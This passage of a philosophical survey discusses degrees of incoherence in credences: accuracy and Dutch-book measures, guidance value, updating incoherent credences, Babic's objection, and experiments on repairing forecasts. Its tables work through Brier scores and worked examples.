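The denominator is close to 1 when x and y are both near 0.5, and close to 0 when one is near 0 and the other near 1. Suppose one person has credence 0.5 in rain and 0.55 in no rain, and another has 0.01 and 0.95. The first forgoes more accuracy by the Brier score (0.00125 against 0.0008) but less by the logarithmic score (about 0.0025 against 0.016). Molinari's principle fixes one measure in advance, so it gives each accuracy-firster a complete ranking, but accuracy-firsters who use different measures can still disagree about which of two people has better credences.

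Uncomputed mathematics is harder for Graded Accuracy Dominance. With a digit of pi, the accuracy an agent is certain to forgo is its entire inaccuracy, so a reasoner with credence 0.1 in each of the ten values forgoes 0.9 on the Brier score. Someone who picks a value at random and becomes certain of it forgoes 2 if the guess is wrong and nothing if it is right. A lucky guesser therefore counts as fully coherent and better than the cautious reasoner. In Omar's case, forgoing less of the accuracy available through logic was plausibly a merit, but the guesser has no better grasp of the digit than the cautious reasoner. Babic argues more generally that luck upsets such rankings. Here the principle amounts to the claim that it is in some sense better to be closer to the truth, which is correct but gives no credit for reasoning well.

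Molinari leaves open whether accuracy-firsters should accept the principle. He knows of no conclusive argument for or against it, and he considers the graded version less compelling than the original ban on dominated credences. He firmly concludes only that accuracy-firsters should hold that less incoherence is better in general if and only if they accept that forgoing less guaranteed accuracy is better.

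Some later work uses the link between incoherence and error without relying on the principle. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* derives bounds on a model's calibration error from its incoherence, before anyone knows the outcomes. Hess and Levine propose training several small programs, called probes, to read credences off a language model's internal states, and they propose a measure of how incoherent the resulting estimates are. They suggest that high incoherence may mean that the model has no belief about the matter, or that the probes failed to find it. Both uses treat incoherence as evidence about something else, so neither needs a ranking of all agents. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calls incoherence in a model's predictions "a warning rather than a verdict", because accuracy determines how much harm it does.

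David Thorstad also challenges the general claim, in a summary of his own work that shares its title with Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence*. He argues that, past a certain point, changes to how people reason that make their judgements more accurate on average often make those judgements more incoherent on average. To see how this can happen, suppose someone has credence 0.2 in q and 0.8 in not-q, and q is true. Good evidence leads them to raise their credence in q to 0.7, but they only have time to lower their credence in not-q to 0.4. Their Brier score improves from 1.28 to 0.25, while their degree of incoherence rises from 0 to 0.005.

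Graded Accuracy Dominance implies that this person was in some sense better before they looked at the evidence. An accuracy-firster can accept that and still recommend looking, since the gain of 1.03 is much larger than the 0.005 the person now forgoes. But then incoherence matters only as a small part of inaccuracy, and someone with limited time may do better to reduce the rest.

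## Whether the same change also improves betting and decisions

People act on their credences, so they have reason to care about more than accuracy. Earlier work suggested that becoming more coherent improves accuracy and, separately, that it reduces guaranteed betting losses. It did not settle whether a single change could do both, a question De Bona and Staffel took up in 2018.

### How the two goals can conflict

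An agent with credence 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q can eliminate the guaranteed loss by lowering the credence in q to 0.4. If q is true, however, this change worsens the agent's Brier score from 0.61 to 0.72. The change would still seem ideal to someone who cares only about Dutch books, because no coherent pair is closer to the original credences by absolute distance, which equals the neutral/max measure.

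A change that is certain to improve accuracy can also increase betting losses. If a reasoner raises their credence in each of the ten possible values of a digit of pi from 0 to 0.1, their Brier score improves, but the neutral/max measure rises from 1 to 1.8. An opponent who knows the digit can now profit by selling the reasoner the nine losing tickets as well as by buying the winning one.

### A path that improves both

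De Bona and Staffel proved that there is always a way to approach coherence that improves both accuracy and betting. One such way is to move in a straight line from the agent's credences c to the nearest coherent credences c*, with distance measured by the scoring rule's divergence. Their 2017 theorem already guarantees that every step along this path improves accuracy. The betting result has a short proof.

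Fix any set of stakes s_i. The agent's guaranteed loss is

G(c) = (sum of s_i·c_i) − (largest value of the sum of s_i·w_i in any world w).

The guaranteed loss G on a fixed set of bets is their total price, which depends on the agent's credences, minus the most they can pay out, which does not. If her credences move a fraction λ of the way from c to the coherent credences c*, to a point c_λ, the guaranteed loss becomes (1 − λ)G(c) + λG(c*). G(c*) is never positive, because coherent credences allow no Dutch book. The guaranteed loss from every existing Dutch book therefore falls by at least a fraction λ, and no new Dutch book appears. Since the stakes stay the same, the neutral/sum and neutral/max measures also fall by at least that fraction.

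| Credences in q and not-q | Neutral/sum | Neutral/max | Brier score if q is true | Brier score if q is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.475 and 0.575 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.60625 | 0.40625 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The claim about accuracy still requires a convex scoring rule to cover an agent who stops partway along the path. The claim about betting depends on the normalisation. The rate of loss never rises along the path, but it may stay the same, because the agent's exposure changes with the agent's prices. For example, if an agent halves a credence of 0.1 in a contradiction, the neutral measures also halve, but the rate of loss stays at 1.

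The betting proof uses only the fact that c* is coherent. A step toward any other coherent credences would cut the guaranteed loss by at least the same fraction, so avoiding Dutch books gives an agent little reason to prefer one coherent target over another.

### A coin with a known chance

The philosopher Jason Konek argues that there is a flaw in using betting losses as the practical half of the case for approximate coherence. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, and so equally safe from Dutch books, but the forecaster's credences are much better to act on.

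In his main example, which comes from earlier work by Joyce and by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, an agent called Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. Joshua's credence in heads is rightly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent credences by squared distance are 0.5 and 0.5. The table compares these with the known chances, 0.2 and 0.8. The last column gives the average of the two Brier scores, weighted by the chances.

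| Credences in heads and tails | Neutral/sum | Brier score if heads | Brier score if tails | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Halfway to 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Moving Joshua's credences toward 0.5 and 0.5 is certain to make them more accurate. Moving them toward the chances is a gamble, because it makes them much less accurate if the coin lands heads. But he has good reason to take that gamble, and it cuts his guaranteed loss by exactly as much as moving toward 0.5 and 0.5 does.

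The difference also matters for his decisions. Suppose that Joshua must choose between two options:

| Option | Value if heads | Value if tails | Expected value by the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If he has credence x in heads and treats tails as having probability 1 − x, F is worth 4 − x to him and G is worth 6 − 7x. He prefers G when x is below 1/3 and F when it is above. His original credence of 0.2 in heads leads him to G, the better option. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 removes his entire guaranteed loss, but a little less than halfway there his credence in heads passes 1/3, and from then on he chooses F and gives up 0.8 in expected value.

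Joshua could instead decide by his credence in tails, treating heads as the remainder. He then prefers G only if that credence is above 2/3, so he wrongly chooses F at both 0.2 and 0.5. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 therefore never corrects his choice when he decides by tails, and it makes his choice wrong when he decides by heads. Moving to 0.2 and 0.8 leaves his credence in heads alone and eventually raises his credence in tails past 2/3, at which point he chooses G whichever credence he uses.

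Konek generalises this to every choice between two options that depends on the coin. Each such choice has a threshold, and acting on a credence leads to the better option if the credence is on the same side of the threshold as the chance. Moving a credence toward the chance never takes it from the right side to the wrong one, but any other move can.

By this standard, an incoherent agent can be better off than a coherent one. Credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails are slightly incoherent, so an opponent can make a Dutch book against them. But in every two-option choice about the coin, they lead to decisions with at least as high an expected value as credences of 0.5 and 0.5 do.

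### Dominated credences and evidence

In 2012, Easwaran and Fitelson used a similar coin example to challenge the accuracy argument itself. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the chance of heads is 0.7, and an agent has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under the Brier score, the coherent credences that dominate this pair have a credence in heads between about 0.53 and 0.57. No dominating credences, coherent or not, keep the 0.7 in heads. If the evidence requires 0.7, it rules out every option that is certain to be more accurate, so being dominated by those options may not be a sign of irrationality.

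Pettigrew (2012), in *Roundtable on Coherence*, presents the objection as a dilemma in which the agent must either remain dominated or ignore some evidence. The accuracy argument works in every case only if agents facing this dilemma should always ignore the evidence.

In a 2013 manuscript, Joyce replies that calling credences dominated does not recommend the ones that dominate them. Churchill, in northern Manitoba, may have better weather than Vostok, in Antarctica, in every season, but saying so is not praise for Churchill's climate. Domination shows that something is wrong with Joshua's credences. To fix them, he should reconsider all his evidence, which leads to credences of 0.2 and 0.8. These do not dominate his original credences.

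Pettigrew suggests a different reply, based on how people justify their credences. An agent starts with initial credences, cites evidence, and shows that updating on it leads to the present credences. If accuracy requires coherent initial credences, and updating by the standard rule keeps them coherent, no such justification can end in incoherent credences. Joshua can justify his credence of 0.2 in heads, but not a credence of 0.2 in each outcome.

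Joyce's reply keeps the requirement of coherence but gives up the idea that we should adopt the dominating credences. That is awkward for graded versions of the argument, which rely on moving toward the nearest coherent credences. Moving this way gives the best guaranteed improvement, but someone who knows the chances does not need a guarantee.

Accuracy theorists can accommodate the chances by strengthening the ban on dominated credences. The stronger rule forbids credences if some alternative has a better expected score on every chance function the evidence leaves open, provided that the alternative is not itself beaten in the same way. For Joshua, only one chance function remains, so the rule selects 0.2 and 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does not explain why agents should defer to chances. Christopher Meacham, in *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential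 Norms?*, doubts that accuracy alone could explain it. He argues that a rule whose advice varies with the evidence can only come from a principle of choice that already mentions evidence, so the value of accuracy is not the rule's only justification.

Staffel (2022) responded to Konek in *Replies to Fitelson and Konek*. She had already limited the application of the theorem about paths in her book, where she presents the theory as a way of evaluating credences. She says there that it cannot tell particular irrational people how to change their credences, since that also depends on their evidence and on what else they could do with the mental effort. Moving directly to the nearest coherent credences is reasonable for an agent who has no information favouring one revision over another. The coin case doesn't refute this, because Joshua has such information, but it does count against treating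 a smaller guaranteed loss as a measure of how useful the credences are.

### Scoring rules as measures of guidance value

Konek wants to keep Staffel's strategy but replace the betting measure with guidance value, which measures how well credences guide action. The mathematics of guidance value comes from a 1989 result by Mark Schervish, one of the three statisticians who developed the betting measures.

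Every two-option choice that depends on a proposition X amounts to deciding whether to buy tickets on X at some price t. Choosing F over G, for example, is equivalent to buying six $1 tickets on heads at 33⅓ cents each, because F is worth 4 more than G if the coin lands heads and 2 less if it lands tails. An agent with credence x buys if x is above t. If X is true, an agent who refuses misses a profit of 1 − t per ticket. If X is false, an agent who buys loses t. Now let m(t) be the weight given to choices with threshold t. The average shortfall from the best available decision is

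- g₁(x) = the integral of (1 − t)·m(t) from x to 1, if X is true;
- g₀(x) = the integral of t·m(t) from 0 to x, if X is false.

Schervish showed that these formulas yield exactly the continuous strictly proper scoring rules, with a different weighting for each rule. Giving every threshold a weight of 2 produces (1 − x)² and x², the Brier score. The weighting 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the logarithmic score, which emphasises decisions that depend on very low or very high probabilities. The spherical score gives nearly three times as much weight to a threshold of 0.5 as to thresholds near 0 or 1. Ben Levinstein argued in 2017 that the right rule for an agent therefore depends on the decisions the agent expects to face. Pettigrew used the same idea in a practical argument for probabilism. By the accuracy theorem, every incoherent credence function has a coherent rival that guides action better on average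 in every world.

Measured by guidance value, with all thresholds counted equally, moving Joshua from credences of 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5 reduces his expected shortfall from 0.68 to 0.5. Raising his credence in heads adds 0.09 to the shortfall, because he accepts bad bets on heads at prices between 20 and 50 cents, including the one contained in F. Raising his credence in tails removes 0.27, because he accepts good bets on tails at those prices. For example, a 40-cent ticket on tails is worth 80 cents by the chances. His original credence in tails supported refusing it, but after the change both credences support buying it. Konek's choice between F and G is a decision in which the repair can only do harm, but the repair is still an improvement for an agent who might face any threshold. Moving to 0.2 and 0.8 is a larger improvement, with an expected shortfall of 0.32.

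### When accuracy and guidance value agree

The scoring rule that suits an agent's decisions may differ from the one that measures accuracy, so a change in credences could still improve accuracy but worsen decisions, or the reverse. Konek's theorem gives conditions under which an agent with credences x in q and y in not-q can avoid this.

Suppose x and y total more than 1. A small change that improves a score in both worlds has to lower both credences. Let r be the decrease in y divided by the decrease in x. Under the Brier score, r must lie between (1 − x)/y and x/(1 − y), which for credences of 0.5 and 0.6 is the familiar range from 0.83 to 1.25. For a rule with weighting m, both limits are multiplied by m(x)/m(y). If accuracy has weighting m and guidance value has weighting n, some small change improves both for certain if and only if the two ranges overlap. This is the case when

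xy / ((1 − x)(1 − y))

is greater than both R and 1/R, where R is m(x)/n(x) divided by m(y)/n(y). If the credences total less than 1, it must be smaller than both. Konek calls the two scoring rules "sufficiently similar" when they meet this condition, and his Similarity Postulate states that reasonable measures of accuracy and guidance value for the same agent always do.

For his example of credences 0.9 in q and 0.2 in not-q, the ranges are:

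| Scoring rule | Smallest r | Largest r |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Brier | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Logarithmic | 0.89 | 2 |

The Brier range overlaps with each of the others, but the spherical and logarithmic ranges do not overlap. An agent who measures accuracy by the spherical score and guidance value by the logarithmic score therefore has no small step that is sure to improve both. The agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.6 does have such a step, because lowering both credences equally is sure to improve the score under all three rules.

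Aaron Bronfman raised a related objection to the accuracy argument in unpublished work. If several scoring rules are legitimate, and each favours different dominating credences that risk a bad score under the others, an agent may be entitled to stay incoherent. The Similarity Postulate rules out the worst form of this conflict between the epistemic and practical rules, but only by assumption.

By adopting the postulate, Konek can do without convexity. This helps the agent with credence 0.3 in q and 1 in not-q, whose first steps toward the nearest coherent credences worsen the spherical score if q is true. To avoid this, r must be at least 1.59, but on that path it is only about 1.5. Moving toward 0.2 and 0.8 instead gives an r of 2. A tenth of the way there, the penalty has fallen from 1.6061 to 1.6015 if q is true and from 0.0809 to 0.0745 if it is false. The theorem guarantees only that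 some sufficiently small step helps, not that every step up to full coherence does.

Konek doesn't defend the postulate, and admits that it is not obvious how to. One difficulty is how to interpret the weights. They could reflect how much the agent cares about deciding well at each threshold, but he rejects this reading as wishful thinking, since caring about a kind of decision doesn't make it more likely to arise. He prefers to read them as the probability that the agent's next decision will have that threshold, which could be either the objective chance or the agent's own credence. On this reading, the weights and the measure of guidance value change from one situation to the next, so accuracy and guidance value might be sufficiently similar on one occasion but not on another.

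Konek also proves the theorem only for a proposition and its negation, so the doctor with six credences about three genes would need a more general version. The theorem is further limited to choices between two options with two possible outcomes. An incoherent agent's credences do not determine the expected value of an option with many outcomes, because different ways of calculating it from the same credences can give different answers. Konek suggests that one could instead ask the agent to estimate such values directly and score those estimates, a method Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane have studied for infinite sets of forecasts.

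## Adding and updating credences when one is already incoherent

The comparisons so far have kept the agent's list of propositions fixed. But an agent who cannot remove all the incoherence in their credences still has to answer new questions and respond to new evidence. A modest aim is to do this without making the incoherence worse.

### New questions

Suppose a football fan has credence 0.4 that their team will win its next match, 0.2 that it will draw and 0.2 that it will lose. The credences total 0.8, so the opponent's rate of gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The fan could calculate a credence that the team will avoid defeat by adding the credences in a win and a draw, which gives 0.6, or by subtracting the credence in a loss from 1, which gives 0.8.

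In 1999, Schervish and colleagues worked out which answers do no further harm. Their theorem covers any quantity X whose value depends on which cell of a partition is true. Let s be the total of the agent's credences in the cells, with s below 1, and let μ be the sum of X's values, each multiplied by the credence in its cell. A price for X leaves the opponent's best rate of gain unchanged if and only if it lies between

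μ + (1 − s)·(lowest value of X) and μ + (1 − s)·(highest value of X).

"Avoids defeat" has the value 1 after a win or a draw and 0 after a loss, so μ is 0.6 and the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8. The fan's two answers are the endpoints of this interval, and any credence between them is equally safe.

The theorem also applies to quantities with more than two values. For example, a ticket that pays $1 per point pays $3 on a win, $1 on a draw and nothing on a loss. For this ticket, μ is $1.40 and the safe prices run from $1.40 to $2.00. If the fan names a price of $1.20, the opponent can buy the ticket along with two tickets that pay $1 on a draw and three that pay $1 on a loss. Together these cost $2.20 and pay $3 whatever the result, a return of 36%. At a price of $1.40, the same tickets cost $2.40 and return 25%, no more than the opponent could already earn.

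The interval's width comes from the 0.2 of probability that the fan's credences leave unassigned. Assigning all of it to a loss gives the lowest safe price, and assigning all of it to a win gives the highest. In the ε-contamination model described earlier, with ε = 0.2, the fan's credences are the lower limits on the probabilities, and the ends of the interval are the lowest and highest expected values of X.

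Seidenfeld and colleagues give a narrower interval for the rate of loss, a measure that divides by the agent's exposure instead of the opponent's. To find the low end, the agent divides the missing 0.2 equally among all the cells except the most valuable one, and to find the high end, among all except the least valuable one. The fan's safe prices for the points ticket then run from $1.50 to $1.80. If credences total more than 1, the agent subtracts the excess in the same way, and if they total exactly 1, the only safe price is μ.

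### The ratio from Bayes' rule

The fan might also want a credence that the team will win, given that the match is not a draw. As a bet, this is a ticket bought at price x that pays $1 after a win, pays nothing after a loss and refunds x after a draw. Its three values are 1, 0 and x, so μ is 0.4 + 0.2x. The safe prices satisfy

0.4 + 0.2x ≤ x ≤ 0.6 + 0.2x,

which means that x lies between 0.5 and 0.75. A coherent agent would divide the credence in a win by the total credence in a win or a loss. For the fan this gives 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, which is inside the interval. Schervish and colleagues call such a value "pseudo-Bayes", because it applies Bayes' rule to numbers that are not probabilities.

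Let p, r and d be the credences in the cells where the bet is won, lost and cancelled. The ratio p/(p + r) is always inside the interval. Solving the inequalities for x gives a lowest safe price of p/(1 − d) and a highest safe price of 1 − r/(1 − d). The three credences total less than 1, so p + r is smaller than 1 − d. This makes p/(p + r) larger than p/(1 − d), so the ratio is above the lower limit. For the same reason, r/(p + r) is larger than r/(1 − d), so the ratio, which equals 1 − r/(p + r), is below the upper limit.

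The ratio also passes the stricter test for the rate of loss, which allows prices from about 0.57 to 0.71. Schervish and colleagues conclude, "You don't have to be coherent to like Bayes' solutions!", and they later based a proposal about learning the digits of pi by simulation on the same idea. But the theorem shows only that the ratio is safe. Prices of 0.5 and 0.75 are just as safe by the opponent's rate of gain, so an incoherent agent needs some other reason to prefer the ratio.

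The fan's price for a bet that is cancelled if the match is a draw is also a credence the fan has now, before the match. Seidenfeld and colleagues warn against confusing this credence with a rule for what to believe after learning that the match was not a draw.

### New evidence

The standard rule for learning is conditionalization. An agent who learns only E should set their new credence in A to their old credence in "A and E" divided by their old credence in E. Philosophers have defended this rule only for agents who start with coherent credences. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel look for a feature that distinguishes good updating plans from bad ones whether or not the agent starts out coherent.

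Their example reuses the names Jane and Clara, but now the two have identical credences. Suppose, to make the numbers concrete, that both have credence 0.4 that their flight will be late because of the weather, 0.4 that it will be late for another reason, 0.9 that it will be late and 0.1 that it will be on time. These credences are incoherent because the two ways of being late add up to only 0.8. If the flight is late, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 that the weather is to blame, and Clara plans to have 0.3. Each will assign the rest to other causes and so be coherent about the cause, but Jane's plan seems to fit their present credences better.

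De Bona and Staffel explain the difference with a Dutch strategy, a Dutch book whose bets the opponent places at two different times. Mia, a coherent traveller, has credence 0.4 in each way of being late, 0.8 in being late and 0.2 in being on time. If she learns that the flight is late, conditionalization would give her credence 0.5 that the weather is the cause, but she plans to have 0.4. The opponent sells her a $1 ticket on "late because of the weather" for 40 cents, and a ticket that pays 40 cents if the flight is on time for 8 cents. If the flight is on time, she has paid 48 cents and gets 40 back. If it is late, the opponent buys the first ticket back at her new price of 40 cents, and she has again lost 8 cents.

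The last of these bets takes place only if the flight is late, so it has the same effect as a bet made today that is void if the flight is on time. A plan to have credence 0.4 after learning E can therefore count as a present credence of 0.4 given E, and the betting measures apply to it as before. De Bona and Staffel use neutral/max and define plan incoherence as the amount by which an agent's plans raise it. Mia's plan raises her neutral/max from 0 to 0.08. Plan incoherence is never negative, because the opponent can ignore the plans and use the old Dutch book.

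A set of plans with no plan incoherence is called "tolerant conditionalization". Such plans always exist, because the agent can take any coherent credence function that is nearest to their own by absolute distance and plan to conditionalize that function instead.

For Jane and Clara, the nearest coherent credences keep 0.9 for a late flight and raise the credences in the two ways of being late by a total of 0.1. The credence in "late because of the weather" can therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5. Dividing by 0.9 gives planned credences from 4/9 to 5/9, or about 0.44 to 0.56. Jane's plan is in this range and adds nothing to her neutral/max of 0.1. Clara's plan raises hers from 0.1 to 0.23, so her plan incoherence is the difference, 0.13.

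### How much the rule settles

A coherent agent's nearest coherent credences are the agent's own. If these include credences in E and in "A and E", tolerant conditionalization allows only one new credence in A, the ordinary ratio of the credence in "A and E" to the credence in E. For other agents, it usually allows a range, which can be wide. If the football fan learns that the match was not a draw, for example, it allows any credence in a win from 0.5 to 0.75.

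Schervish and colleagues' theorem gives the same interval. When credences in a partition total less than 1, the coherent credence functions nearest by absolute distance are exactly those that lower none of the credences, and these functions also set the limits on the safe prices. De Bona and Staffel prove a more general version, in which an agent's credences are lower limits on a set of probability functions. The acceptable plans are those that come from conditionalizing some member of the set.

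Other measures of distance narrow the options. Under squared distance, the fan has only one nearest coherent credence function, which adds about 0.067 to each credence and leads to a credence of 0.636 in a win. Plans formed this way have another benefit, which De Bona and Staffel call stability: the agent could keep the plans, change only the present credences, and be more accurate in every possible world. They also prove that if the initial credences are in a partition, some plan satisfies both the betting version of the rule and the version based on any given proper scoring rule. The fan's 0.636 satisfies both.

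The ordinary ratio is less reliable outside a partition. Suppose a traveller has the same credences as Jane, except for 0.2 in an on-time flight, and also has credence 4/9 in the weather given that the flight is late, which is 0.4/0.9, as the ratio formula requires. But the only plan that adds no guaranteed loss is to adopt credence 0.5 in the weather on learning that the flight is late. The traveller's credence of 0.9 in being late differs from the total of 0.8 for its two causes, so there are two possible ratios, 0.4/0.9 and 0.4/0.8. The theorem about pseudo-Bayes values covers only the second, which is calculated from the causes.

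Updating by one's existing conditional credences can also increase one's sure loss. If Clara already has credence 0.3 in the weather given a late flight, planning to adopt 0.3 when she learns the flight is late still adds 0.13 to her sure loss, while planning to adopt 4/9 adds nothing. De Bona and Staffel cite experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which people's credences in one event differed depending on whether they supposed or learned that another had occurred, so such mismatches are probably common.

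De Bona and Staffel do not present tolerant conditionalization as a requirement or as a procedure people could follow. It suits agents who have no idea where their incoherence comes from. Someone who discovers the particular mistake should correct it, even if the correction violates the rule. If the rule is applied strictly, an agent who "learns" only a tautology satisfies it by moving all the way to the nearest coherent credences, which people with limited time cannot do. For them, the more useful part of the proposal is the amount of plan incoherence, which can be used to rank plans that all fall short of the rule.

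### Babic's coin toss

By contrast, Babic (2021) argues that updating undermines the idea of ranking incoherent agents at all. Babic finds the betting argument for approximate coherence compelling but objects to the accuracy-based one, starting from the premise that luck should not affect judgements of rationality. A forecaster who uses all the evidence well and gives rain a probability of 0.7 is no less rational if the day turns out dry.

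Babic uses this to derive a principle called comparative consistency. If one agent's credences about an unknown quantity are less incoherent than another's, they should not become more incoherent than the other's after both agents update on the same evidence, whatever that evidence is. Coherent agents who conditionalize satisfy the principle because they stay coherent.

The counterexample concerns the unknown chance θ that a certain coin lands tails. Each agent spreads credence over the values of θ from 0 to 1 as a curve, and the area under any part of the curve is the credence that θ lies there. For a coherent agent the total area is 1. Agent A's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which strongly favours a coin biased towards tails. Agent B's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which favours a biased coin but is neutral about the direction. Both agents toss the coin once and multiply their curves by the chance of the result,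 θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads. The total areas are:

| | Before the toss | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| Agent B | π (3.14) | π/2 (1.57) | π/2 (1.57) |

Before the toss, A is infinitely far from every coherent credence function. B has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 4.35 from uniform credences and about 3.6 from the nearest coherent ones, which are B's own divided by π. If the coin lands tails, B remains less incoherent. If it lands heads, A becomes perfectly coherent and B does not, although both agents followed the same rule and neither controlled the coin. Babic shows that the same reversal is possible after any finite number of tosses, though it becomes less likely as the tosses increase.

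### What the counterexample assumes

The agents violate only one law of probability, that total credence must be 1. Their credences still add up correctly across separate ranges of θ. Babic sets violations of additivity aside, so the example does not cover people like Jane and Clara, whose credence in a whole differs from the sum of their credences in its parts.

The infinite area looks like a weak point, since no credence on a scale from 0 to 1 can be infinite, but the argument doesn't need it. Suppose there are only two possibilities, a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads and a coin with a 0.9 chance of tails, and three agents update as Babic describes:

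| Credences in the heads-biased and tails-biased coins | Total before | Total after heads | Total after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first agent starts closer to coherence than the second and stays closer after tails, but it ends up further away after heads. So the reversal also occurs with ordinary credences.

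The third agent shows where it comes from. This agent starts fully coherent and has a total of 0.5 after the toss, whichever way the coin lands. After tails, the first agent, who was incoherent from the start, is closer to coherence than the third. Conditionalization ends with dividing by the new total, and Babic's agents skip that step. Without it, the total mostly reflects how strongly the agent's credences predicted the result. Mia skipped the same step when she planned to have credence 0.4 in the weather, and it cost her 8 cents.

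If the agents do divide by the total, the reversal disappears. After heads, A and B are both coherent, and after tails only B is, so B is never less coherent than A. Babic anticipates this reply and answers that such a rule removes every finite violation of normalisation in a single update, so after learning, approximate coherence would measure little beyond whether the total is finite. That is true of agents who follow tolerant conditionalization perfectly, but the incoherence of people who update imperfectly can still be measured.

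Babic's rule also isn't needed to preserve an agent's incoherence. After multiplying by the chances, each agent could rescale to the total they started with. In the second table, the first agent would still have a total of 0.9 after either result, and the second would still have 0.8, so their absolute distances from coherence would stay at 0.1 and 0.2 and their ranking would not change. Babic supports the unnormalised rule with the martingale principle, by which an agent's present prediction should equal the average of the predictions the agent expects to make after the next observation. But Babic also points out that rescaling doesn't affect these predictions, which depend only on the proportions between credences. The principle therefore supports the rule's proportions but not any particular total.

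Babic's other defence is that statisticians often use starting curves with an infinite area, which nobody can normalise before updating. Babic adds that banning these curves would make the permission to update depend on how one describes the problem, since a legitimate curve for one quantity often becomes infinite in area when the quantity is transformed. This is mistaken, because a change of variable preserves the total area. In Babic's example, a flat curve over the log-odds of the coin already has an infinite area before the transformation, because log-odds range over all real numbers. Such curves are still useful in practice, but statisticians can use them to reach a finite result without treating them as anyone's degrees of belief.

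### Should a ranking survive new evidence?

Comparative consistency is also open to doubt. Suppose Noor and Sam both have credence 0.1 that their flight will be late. Conditional on a late flight, Noor has credence 0.6 that she will miss her connection and 0.6 that she will catch it. Sam has the same two credences about his own connection conditional on an on-time flight. Their credences are otherwise coherent. Before the flight, neutral/max is 0.02 for Noor and 0.18 for Sam, because Noor's mistake concerns a case that both consider unlikely.

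If they learn that the flight is late and adopt the credences they already had for that case, Noor's neutral/max rises to 0.2 and Sam's falls to 0. Something neither of them controls has reversed their ranking. This should not trouble anyone, because the news has made Noor's one incoherent set of opinions relevant and Sam's irrelevant.

Babic replies to a related objection, that approximate coherence only concerns credences at a single time, by restating the principle without reference to time. In this version, an agent's present credences include commitments for heads and for tails, and an assessment of the agent should not treat the two differently. But Noor's and Sam's cases show that they should sometimes be treated differently, since the same person can have orderly opinions about one possibility and confused opinions about another.

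Assessing people before the evidence arrives better addresses the concern about luck. Plan incoherence does this, because it covers an agent's plans for every possible result and has the same value whichever result occurs. A person's degree of incoherence after the toss still describes their credences at that point, but it is weak evidence of how well they reasoned in reaching them.

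## Whether less incoherent forecasts are more accurate in practice

Moving to the nearest coherent credences is certain to improve accuracy, but the theorem doesn't establish how much real forecasts gain. No theorem guarantees that less incoherent people are more accurate than others, so that is a question for experiments. Researchers have studied both questions with students, amateur forecasters and, more recently, language models.

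### Repairing forecasts that people have already made

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed replacing a set of forecasts with the coherent set closest to it in squared distance. Suppose a forecaster gives one event credence 0.95, a second event 0, and both events together 0.6. The nearest coherent credences keep the 0.95 and move the other two to 0.3. Finding them is easy for three forecasts but very slow for a large panel, because the panel's forecasts can involve a huge number of possible worlds. Osherson and Vardi's search program took hours on forecasts from 47 people.

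Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, cut this to about ten seconds. Their program makes forecasts coherent in groups of at most three, such as those for two events and their conjunction, and cycles through the groups until the numbers settle. No step can worsen the total Brier score, whatever the outcomes. The result may not be fully coherent, since checking small groups would miss the incoherence in the doctor's six credences about three genes. This made little difference on the stock forecasts, where the average Brier score was 0.273 with the fast method and 0.272 when each person's forecasts were made fully coherent.

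They tested the method on five sets of forecasts from a total of 160 people. Business students forecast share prices, students forecast economic indicators, basketball fans forecast two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners forecast local house prices and pollution. Each person judged 10 basic events and 24 combinations, such as "p and q" or "p or not-q". The scores below are averages per forecast, so someone who answered 0.5 to everything would score 0.25.

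| Forecasts | People | Original | Each person repaired | Simple average of the panel | Whole panel repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houses and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

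Repairing each person's forecasts separately cut the error by between 9% and 19%, a substantial gain for a method that uses no information about the outcomes. However, the share-price and housing forecasts were worse than answering 0.5 to everything, both before and after the repair.

The last column treats the panel's forecasts as if they all came from one person, so disagreement also counts as incoherence. If two people have credences of 0.3 and 0.5 in the same event, both must move to a common value. The guarantee then covers the panel's total error, but an individual member may end up less accurate. Averaging is the simplest repair, and it accounts for much of the gain. Enforcing the logical relations between events cut the error by a further 14% for share prices, but by only 3% for economic indicators and the second basketball game.

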